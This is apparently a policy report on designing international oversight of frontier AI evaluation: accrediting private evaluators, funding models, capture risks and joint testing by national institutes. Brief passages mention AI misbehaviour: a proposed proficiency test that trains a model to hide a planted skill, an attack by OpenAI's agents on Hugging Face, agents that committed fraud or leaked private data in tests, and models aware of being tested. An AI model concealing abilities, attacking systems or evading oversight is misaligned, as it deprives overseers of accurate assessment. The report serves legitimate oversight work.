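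A flexible rule on conflicts of interest would suit such a small pool better than a complete ban. Experts could help test a company from their own country as long as they did not choose the tasks, score the results or sign the report. Cuba wanted similar limits in 1997, when it opposed giving lent staff supervisory, policy or confidential work. Even the United States accepted that UN employees should not report to lent staff. The agency would need some permanent staff to make those decisions, and it would have to disclose who had lent each member of the team.

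The two exceptions in the UN's 1997 decision would fit an AI agency quite well. The agency could borrow a first team while members settled its budget, and later borrow people with rare skills, such as judging weapons instructions. Loans of the first kind should start with an end date and a funded permanent post to replace them. Otherwise member states would have little reason to pay for the post while a lent expert was doing the job for free.

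## Private evaluators accredited by the agency

Private evaluators already have trained staff, working test software and, in a few cases, desks inside the developers' offices. An agency could accredit them and publish a register instead of employing them, so it would need far fewer staff than the 90 in the earlier cost example. But someone would still have to choose and pay an evaluator for each model, and the developer usually does both now.

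### From application to withdrawal

An AI agency could adapt the fairly standard steps that accreditors in other fields use. The applicant first declares who owns and funds it, and which developers its staff have worked for or hold shares in. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that assessors should disclose their commercial relationships before work begins. Schellman sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from strict entry rules, but disclosure places very little burden on an honest applicant.

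The agency and the applicant then agree on a scope, the list of tests the accreditation will cover. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier for everyone, with extra endorsements for specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. A team that is good at catching deceptive models may know nothing about viruses, and a general licence would not show that.

Next, the agency would check the applicant's competence and security. Its assessors would read past reports, interview staff and watch a test in progress. They would also inspect how the applicant stores secret tasks and protects its computers. Existing accreditors could do some of this work. The testing industry's trade body and Britain's national accreditor have formed a consortium on AI, which the IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, has joined. But accreditors would need help from AI specialists to judge whether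 an applicant can draw out a model's full abilities.

A proficiency test would directly measure how well an applicant uncovers a model's abilities. The agency could take an open model, teach it to solve an invented type of puzzle, and train it to hide this ability from anyone who prompts it carelessly. The agency would then know what the applicant ought to find. Planted abilities may be easier to find than natural ones, so the test would work better for rejecting weak applicants than for ranking good ones.

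The test would have to be fairly long. With five planted skills and a pass mark of four, a good team that finds each skill 90% of the time would pass about 92% of the time, but a weak team that finds each one 60% of the time would still pass about a third of the time. With 20 planted skills and a pass mark of 16, the good team would pass 96% of the time and the weak one 5%.

An applicant that passes gets a fixed-term licence with conditions. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, includes some suitable ones. It calls for full editorial control, limits on non-disclosure agreements, and protection from retaliation by developers. It would let a company redact findings only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.

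The agency would keep checking evaluators after licensing them. It could make unannounced visits, read samples of their transcripts, repeat some of their tests and set a new proficiency test every year. If an evaluator's work deteriorated, the agency could suspend its licence for one speciality or withdraw it altogether. It would then have to decide which of the evaluator's earlier findings were still valid.

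An agency can credibly threaten to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation only if others can take over the work. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. An AI agency with two accredited evaluators for biological risks would be very reluctant to remove one.

### The evaluators available today

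Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. Most private evaluators have a speciality. Apollo Research mainly tests for deception and SecureBio for biological risks, while Transluce concentrates on white-box methods.

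Eight organisations, all in the United States or Britain, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. It now has twelve members (Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*). The wider market is a little more varied, since the EU's contractors include Paris-based Capgemini. But Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. An agency whose evaluators were nearly all American or British would have trouble persuading Beijing that they were neutral.

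Large consultancies are now entering the market. In September 2026 Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Spread evenly, that would be at least $200 million a year each, more than twice AISI's budget, though it is unclear how much will pay for evaluation.

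Evaluators' access to models has improved quickly this year. In January most had only black-box access and rarely got a model more than a few weeks before launch. Some developers capped queries so low that testers could hardly work, or changed the model during the test. By October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and METR will publish its risk assessments.

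OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Under one, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, with limits on what they can see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let them explain those limits publicly. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

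Embedded teams would soon use up the supply of evaluators. A team of six working for four months does 24 person-months of work, about twice as much as the full evaluation in the earlier example. Keeping two such teams in each of six companies all year would require 72 people, more than METR and Apollo Research combined employed in January. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers to do audits part-time. Doing so could also help an agency find evaluators outside the United States and Britain.

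The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers another reason to use outside evaluators. It asks companies whose models could pose systemic risks to give evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Signatories must undergo external evaluation if they can find a qualified assessor. An international register of accredited evaluators would make it harder for a company to claim that there were none.

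Evaluators get most of their money from philanthropists and developers, and some of the developers' support comes in kind. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. An investigation is different from an evaluation, but the sum is close to the $0.5 million assumed earlier for computing. An evaluator that accepted no fees could therefore still depend on a developer for the most expensive part of its work.

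### Four levels of assurance

An accredited evaluator's report could mean very different things depending on what the evaluator had seen. The table details the four levels that Brundage and colleagues describe, with cost estimates they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, a few internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
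| 2: moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and any system or decision the auditor wants to examine | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
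| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus the computing hardware, with inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, the auditor mostly relies on the company's own description of its system. A typical conclusion might be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it is testing is the one customers get. Thirty audits a year at this level would cost at least $30 million, somewhat more than the $24 million for computing and specialists in the earlier example.

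The fourth level is meant for cases where one side expects the other to cheat, such as an agreement between the United States and China. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought this level might be possible by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. An agency that opened before then could accredit evaluators only for the lower levels, which would give governments that distrusted each other much less assurance than they wanted. The agency should print the level on every report, because a politician who reads that an accredited evaluator found no serious danger may not ask how thorough the evaluation was.

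The levels also affect who may pay. At the third level, Brundage and colleagues would no longer let the audited company pay its auditor.

### Who chooses and who pays

An agency could leave both decisions to developers, or it could assign evaluators itself and pay them from a levy or its own budget.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Source of the money | What an evaluator risks by reporting a danger |
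|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer, from the agency's register | The developer | Its next contract |
| Common fund | The agency | A levy on all developers | Little, if the levy is compulsory |
| Agency pays | The agency | Member states | Pressure from a state that wants to protect its developer |

When developers pay evaluators directly, an evaluator can lose business even if its fee does not depend on the result, because the developer can hire somebody else next time. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it announced its agreement with Accenture. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money but is paying Accenture itself because neither exists yet. The AI Evaluator Forum argues in a letter published the same day that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would probably not meet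 that condition, because it is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Accountants have faced this conflict. Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an auditor who upset Enron risked losing both fees. Some rules for auditors now treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. Frontier AI has too few developers for such a limit to work easily. An evaluator with six developers as equal clients and no other income would get about 17% of its fees from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet a 15% limit, or ten to meet a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work.

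If developers paid into a common fund, the amount each paid would not depend on who tested its models. A $30 million fund would cost six developers an average of $5 million each. An annual levy would be better than a fee for each test, because developers charged per test could pay less by submitting fewer models. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* recommends that the fund be managed independently, partly because competition authorities may object when rival companies pool their money.

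A voluntary fund would still give developers some influence. If one of six equal contributors stopped paying after a harsh report, the fund would lose a sixth of its income. But the agency could spread that loss across all the evaluators, so the one that wrote the report would not bear it alone.

If the agency paid evaluators from its own budget, they would no longer depend on developers for money, but they would be exposed to pressure from states. A government could threaten to withhold its contribution if the agency kept assigning a strict evaluator to its national champion. Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers as possible payers, since an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. Insurer funding would work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, because an insurer has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond its policy limit.

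None of these arrangements would stop a developer from restricting access. The fund or the agency should at least pay for computing, so that evaluators do not have to ask the company they are testing for free credits.

### What the agency could take from national proposals

American politicians and researchers have proposed several ways to organise private evaluators. The best known would create independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, developers would pay these organisations. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Sexton worries that the organisations could end up approving safety claims without proper scrutiny, and notes that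 the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. An international agency could copy the 72-hour rule, but it should require evaluators to notify the agency and the developer's government at the same time, so that the government could not withhold a warning.

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 813, in August. It would have the state certify verification organisations by January 2028, about sixteen months after the bill passed. An international agency could take longer, since California already has a government, a budget and courts. The agency could save time by giving provisional licences to evaluators that a trusted national or state authority had already approved.

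The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) deals more directly with the conflict of interest. Its clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect an opt-in fee from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Having a neutral body assign the auditors is the part most worth copying. The opt-in fee may be unavoidable at first, but developers with the most to hide would have the most reason not to pay it.

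Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different model in July, a standards body resembling FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers under a government regulator. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. The test run and review alone take 28 days in the earlier timetable, so a full evaluation would fit into that window only if evaluators had arranged access and prepared their tests beforehand.

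The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to the way banks paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends using companies' money for shared testing equipment but not for defining what "safe" means. An international agency could easily adopt this division, with member states paying for the standards and a levy on developers paying for the tests. The article predicts that allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body set international standards, and an international agency might win acceptance abroad more easily.

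Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. To prevent any one government from capturing it, they suggest that several governments appoint and remove its board members. The American board survived a political fight in 2025 over whether to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. One country's legislature could not abolish an international agency as easily, although a large member could leave it.

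Singapore and Dubai have concentrated on companies that sell or use AI. In 2025, Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired businesses using AI with specialist testers. An agency could arrange similar pairings to give new evaluators experience before they tested a frontier model. Dubai awards an AI Seal to approved suppliers and has told its government departments to buy AI services only from companies that hold one. An agency's member states could refuse to buy models that no accredited evaluator had tested, which would put pressure on developers before any treaty gave the agency a right of access.

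Scope matters in all these schemes. New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

The agency might not have to wait for any of these bills to pass. In September AI companies signed a White House accord promising to use outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai notes that the accord does not define who qualifies. The agency could propose that evaluators on its register qualify, and companies could start using the register voluntarily.

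### How the Moscow anti-doping laboratory failed

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) accredits about 30 laboratories that it does not run and sends them control samples to check their work. Chemists at the Moscow laboratory could detect banned drugs, but Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA in 2016, found that they told Russia's sports ministry when a sample looked positive. The ministry decided which athletes to protect, and the laboratory reported those athletes' samples as clean.

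Proficiency tests are poor at catching this kind of fraud. The control samples did not come from Russian athletes, so the ministry had no reason to protect them, and the laboratory could analyse them honestly and keep its accreditation. An AI evaluator could similarly report planted skills honestly and pass every proficiency test, yet still be lenient with one developer, because it would nearly always know whose model it was testing.

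Whistleblowers and journalists exposed the fraud. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for Russia's national anti-doping agency, had been contacting WADA since 2010, but WADA did not open a full investigation until the German broadcaster ARD aired his allegations in December 2014. That month the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had more than 1,400 samples destroyed shortly before WADA's inspectors arrived. WADA suspended the laboratory in November 2015, after a commission reported on the destruction, and later revoked its accreditation. Rodchenkov moved to the United States and in 2016 described how Russian officials had swapped athletes' urine at the Sochi Winter Olympics.

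An AI agency could keep evidence from being destroyed more easily than WADA could. Evaluators' software could send the agency a copy of every transcript while a test was running, so nobody could delete an awkward result later. The agency would also need a confidential reporting channel for evaluators' and developers' staff, and the power to investigate what they reported.

The Moscow laboratory answered to a government, so national institutes could also fail as it did. Private evaluators in the United States and Britain are much freer from government control, but they still have to obey the law. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information. An American evaluator might therefore find something dangerous and be unable to explain it fully to an international agency.

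### How shipowners pay for their own inspections

Governments delegate much of the safety inspection of ships to classification societies, private organisations that write technical rules and check that shipowners follow them. The country where a ship is registered authorises the society, but the shipowner chooses and pays it. This is equivalent to AI developers paying their own evaluators, and it has lasted well over a century.

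The best evidence on how well classification societies do their job comes from port inspectors, whom shipowners neither choose nor pay. In European and North Atlantic ports, they board foreign ships, detain the dangerous ones, and record when a classification society was partly responsible. They hold the largest societies responsible for a detention in well under 1% of inspections, but some small societies much more often. The true failure rate is probably higher, because inspectors spend only a short time aboard and blame a society only when the link is clear.

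Failures by private certifiers can do great damage. The tanker *Erika* broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. The Italian classification society RINA had recently renewed the ship's certificate, and French courts convicted it for its part in the disaster. When the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain three years later, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified it, but lost in the American courts.

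After the *Erika* disaster, the EU tightened its supervision of classification societies. European inspectors now check them regularly, and the Commission can fine them or withdraw their recognition. Shipping therefore offers some support for letting developers pay their evaluators, provided that someone else inspects the result and publishes each evaluator's failure rate. However, AI evaluators' mistakes would be harder to spot. A port inspector can see a corroded hull, but a dangerous ability that an evaluator missed might go unnoticed until someone uses it.

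### Can an agency prevent capture?

Evaluators may come to serve the companies they are supposed to check, even without bribery. Bak-Coleman thinks the members of the AI Evaluator Forum are already closely tied to industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much research on AI risk. The chief executive of one organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Such ties do not prove bias, since most people who can test frontier models learned to do so in or near the companies. But twelve organisations with overlapping staff and funders may miss the same problems, so an agency that consulted several of them might get fewer independent opinions than it thought.

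Random assignment is the reply with the best evidence. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested it in an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Under the existing system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

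The experiment changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. It suggests that an agency should adopt all the changes together. Rechecking results would be harder for AI than for factory smoke, because two honest evaluators can get different scores from the same model.

Random assignment also requires enough eligible evaluators to choose from. If the agency had accredited three for biological risks and two had recently worked for the developer, only one would be eligible and the assignment could not be random. Embedded evaluators stay with a company for long periods, so the agency would draw a new team perhaps every two years instead of for each test. A developer might refuse to admit a team it had not chosen, and unless a law required access, the agency could do little except publish the refusal.

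Pooled fees would give developers less control over evaluators' income and make evaluators less dependent on a few charities. Staff might still favour a developer they hoped to join later, so the agency would still need cooling-off periods. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies do specific technical tasks on an audit but not lead it.

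Liability is harder to get right. The threat of a lawsuit might make evaluators more careful, as the *Erika* judgment presumably did for classification societies. But a non-profit with a few dozen staff could not pay for even a small part of the damage from a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues fear that evaluators would sensibly decline to test the riskiest models, where outside testing matters most. A developer whose share price fell after a bad report might also sue the evaluator, and would have far more money for lawyers.

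Member states could protect evaluators from such lawsuits as long as they followed the agency's rules and reported honestly. An evaluator that invented results or skipped tests would lose the protection and its licence. The developer should remain liable for the harm its model does even if an accredited evaluator has passed it. Otherwise it could avoid liability for the price of an evaluation.

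## A network of national institutes

An agency could also leave testing to the government institutes that already do it. Several of them have staff, software and budgets, and the British and American institutes have tested closed models. The agency would mainly have to coordinate them. But one government's findings help other governments only if those governments trust the findings. The institutes already belong to a network, NAAIMES, but its ten members have no rule for deciding when to trust each other's findings.

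### How far institutes can pool their work

Methods are the easiest thing to share. Any institute can use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, on any model it chooses. Each institute still does all its own testing and takes on no obligation to the others.

Institutes can also divide up a single test. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, one institute might write the tasks, another run the model and a few more read the transcripts. This saves effort, but the institutes that only read transcripts have to trust the one that ran the model.

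If two institutes run the same test separately and compare scores afterwards, they need less trust. Matching scores are good evidence that the result does not come from one team's mistake, unless both used the same faulty tool.

Mutual recognition goes furthest, because each government treats another institute's result as if its own institute had produced it, as some governments do for telecoms equipment. A developer would then face one test instead of ten.

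Institutes could save a lot of money by recognising each other's results. In the earlier example, computing and specialists cost $0.8 million per evaluation, so ten institutes that each tested the same 30 models would spend $240 million a year on computing and specialists. If two institutes tested each model and the others accepted their results, the total would fall to $48 million, and each institute would do six evaluations a year instead of 30. They would still have to pay for ten core teams and any secure sites they wanted.

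Just before the network's members first met, the Washington think tank CSIS published *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), which argued for the network partly on the grounds of economies of scale. CSIS also hoped for a common measure on which each country could set its own limits. But the network's founding statement, signed in Seoul in May 2024, set no specific goals. It suggested that members might coordinate research, share information, develop best practices, and exchange or jointly develop evaluations. They have since done some of each, but they have only occasionally repeated each other's tests and do not formally recognise each other's results.

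### Three joint exercises

NAAIMES members published three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The models they tested are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the reasons the institutes got different results are still relevant.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They wanted to compare methods rather than learn about the model, so they used public question sets that were probably already too easy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's.

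All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much room the model had for its reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes some unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 for the American team, 77.5 for Singapore's and 73.3 for the British. The gap came from different but valid methods, not a bug. The American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions it gave the model, while the other two used basic instructions.

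The British and American teams each reported a margin of error of less than half a point, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. The margins covered chance variation within one set-up, but not differences between set-ups. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80, the model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the British or Singaporean tests.

Singapore and Japan led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and attempts to trick the model. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan the Japanese ones, to see whether a different computing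 set-up changed the results.

Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. Another AI model also scored every answer and disagreed with the reviewers more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu, an Indian language, at 15.0%.

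The automated scorer was often too lenient, because it gave a model credit for a warning even when harmful information followed. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and an institute relying on the scorer alone would have missed 40 of them. The scorer never rejected an answer that the reviewers had accepted. Japan's reviewers could see the scorer's verdicts as they worked, which may have increased their agreement with it.

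Translation sometimes changed the test. A prompt asking the model to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it in Malay, which sounds much more innocent. Canada's reviewers judged Cantonese answers under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired under that law, so a prompt meant to invite a copyright violation no longer did. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed sharply, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Governments would have to agree on whose law applied before they could recognise each other's results on questions like these.

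The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate strand on hacking, which Britain led. The strand tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal French test with 13,000 prompts. All participants used the evaluation software Inspect from the start, which saved the time that the pilot's teams had spent reconciling their methods.

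In the third exercise, in July 2025, members tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others gave it a chance to leak private information. The agents behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks on average. Human reviewers and automated scorers disagreed far more often than they had over chat answers. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the average disagreement rate was about 23% for one scorer and 28% for the other.

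In the hacking strand, which Britain led, three institutes came closest to repeating each other's work. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran baseline tests on two open models to make sure their set-ups matched. Each then varied different settings. They used a version of Cybench built by the American institute, although the United States did not take part.

Doubling the amount of text these models could process and produce, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, brought almost no extra successes. Chance mattered much more. On Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks, one model solved 45 of the tasks in some of its ten attempts at each but not in others. Two institutes that each made one attempt at each task could have disagreed about more than half of them without either making a mistake.

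Shared tests can also spread errors. The instructions for one Intercode task named the wrong file, and four of ten attempts failed because of it. Any institute that repeated the task would have had the same problem. A network that wants repeat tests to catch mistakes should run at least some of them with tasks and software built by a different team.

None of the three reports describes a test of an unreleased model. The exercises therefore show how institutes cooperate when access is easy and no product launch depends on the result. An agency would need the institutes to cooperate under much more pressure.

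### What the members have agreed in writing

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is the first best-practice document from the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It covers only existing tests that are scored by software or another AI model.

Much of the guidance would prevent problems that the exercises exposed. Evaluators should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. They should begin with small runs, read transcripts, keep full logs, and record the model version and every setting. If the pilot's teams had done all this beforehand, they would probably have caught the GSM8K bug sooner.

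The members also warn against adjusting a test on the same questions that produce the final score, which they call one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. The resulting instructions may work well on those questions but on few others. The members suggest splitting the questions into three sets. With 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with two to five, use 140 to 160 to improve the instructions, and keep 40 to 60 unseen for the final score.

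The guidance would have left the SQuAD2.0 gap in place, because the members want the same scoring for every model but let evaluators vary the instructions and settings according to what they want to learn. An evaluator interested in a model's best performance should improve the instructions, while one interested in typical use may not want to. Both the American and the British approach would have been acceptable, as long as each team documented its choices. An agency that wanted a single score would have to choose between them itself.

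The document leaves out most of what an agency would find hardest, including tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people. The network break-in test is out of scope because it involves an agent, as is AISI's attempt to get anthrax instructions from a chatbot, which tested safeguards. The members also give no guidance on interpreting results, so two institutes could follow every recommendation and still disagree about whether a score was dangerous.

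The members acknowledge that they have not settled whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, or what an evaluator short of money should do first. They also do not know how to measure a model's awareness of being tested when the model does not mention it.

Some members have since proposed their own answers, which AISI summarises. France's institute would start with light tests and ask which results would change a decision. Canada's would publish the purpose and method of every test but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a safeguard. Singapore's recommends testing whole systems in realistic conditions. These are the views of individual institutes, not network policy. The members plan to agree further guidance, especially on agents.

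### Who designed the tests and who ran them

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to test anything by itself. To describe this problem, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, and they divide design authority into two kinds. An institute with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to score it, while one with content authority supplies tasks, data or languages within somebody else's rules.

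Adan and colleagues used published accounts of the three exercises to code what each institute did. This gave them 29 records: ten for each of the first two exercises and nine for the third, which the United States did not join. Seven records show no role, because the pilot's report names only the three institutes that led it. The table covers the other 22 and gives each count out of the exercises in which the institute has a recorded role.

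| Institute | Led | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
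| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Every institute that led an exercise, or a strand of one, also ran models in it. Other institutes ran models on only five occasions, and Australia's accounted for two of those. In July 2025, the EU AI Office ran hacking tests that others had designed.

Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. In February 2025 Kenya's staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis of them. By July they had more say over the content and wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Singapore still ran those tasks on its own platform, with its own scoring rules. Three other institutes without a lead role also designed new parts of that exercise, and all three ran models.

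Canada's role was similar to Kenya's, although Canada is far richer. Canadian staff translated prompts, reviewed answers and wrote language analyses. Adan and colleagues therefore argue that the division of work reflects how members organise the exercises, not just national wealth.

A government can afford to run at least the smaller models. Gemma 2, one of the two models in the February exercise, has 27 billion weights, which take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. It would fit on a single H100 chip, which cost about $31,000 in 2025. Kenya would also have needed skilled engineers to run it.

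Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. When African researchers designed a project but depended on others for infrastructure, they never achieved more than partial independence. Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and in both the researchers controlled the design and the infrastructure. One was a South African university project that used its own computers and paid cloud services, with no outside funding. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern results partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence.

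Adan and colleagues' evidence on scoring is less convincing. In July 2025 the automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya ran no models. They conclude that the scorers worked worst for those with the least control over the scorers, though they do not claim that lack of control caused the failures.

The February exercise does not fit this pattern. The largest disagreement was for Japanese, although Japan had co-led the work and run its own tests. Kiswahili was not among the six languages with a gap above 5%. Some of the failures may reflect a shortage of training data in certain languages, which giving Kenya more control would not fix by itself. But if Kenya's staff had controlled the scoring, they could have corrected a bad scorer as soon as they noticed it.

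Published documents cannot settle some of these questions. "No documented run" means nobody reported one, so Kenya or Canada may have run models privately. Either country may also have chosen to specialise in languages. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how members negotiated their roles.

Official accounts differ on who led the July exercise. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Britain, Japan and Singapore as leaders, but Seah and colleagues name only Britain and Singapore.

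A country's record may also not show who did the work. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations for the February exercise, including CSIRO's Data61, a government research group, and the university-based AI Institute at UNSW. An agency would need to know whether an institute's own staff could repeat a test if the outside researchers were busy.

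Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and get models and computing power directly. They also recommend that participants have written access terms lasting several years, and be free to publish separately and keep the tools they helped build. An agency could do most of this at little cost for open models, but would again need the developers' agreement for closed ones.

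### The case against a central overseer

Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet governance, thinks leaders should be wary of creating any new global institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports the leaders' September call for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, but wants countries to build expertise from the bottom up and connect it.

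The argument rests on the history of the internet, which no single body runs. One organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries manage the numbers that identify networks. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, the United States set up a centre to coordinate responses to security emergencies. Countries, companies and universities created their own response teams, and the centre did not become a world authority. In 1990 a forum called FIRST began connecting the teams.

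Komaitis accepts that AI is much more concentrated than the internet, but thinks expertise should be close to where people use the technology. Someone in Nairobi might notice a risk involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Not every country would need a laboratory for frontier models, as long as evaluations in London and Nairobi were comparable.

The July exercise supports the point about local knowledge. Kenya's staff contributed ten fraud tasks, and native speakers in several countries caught errors that the automated scorers had missed. A central laboratory could hire speakers of ten languages, but it would have trouble keeping up with how fraudsters work in each country.

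The exercises are weaker evidence that institutes can make their results comparable just by cooperating. Three of the best-equipped institutes in the world tested the same open model on the same reading questions and got scores up to 9.4 points apart. They needed weekly meetings and each other's code to understand their differences, even though they had no commercial secrets to protect.

The internet comparison is weakest on access. A university's security team can inspect the university's computers after an attack, but an AI institute in Nairobi does not control the closed models that Kenyans use and may not be able to afford enough queries to test them properly. Networks also adopt common internet standards because they could not communicate without them. An AI developer suffers no similar loss if two institutes cannot compare their results.

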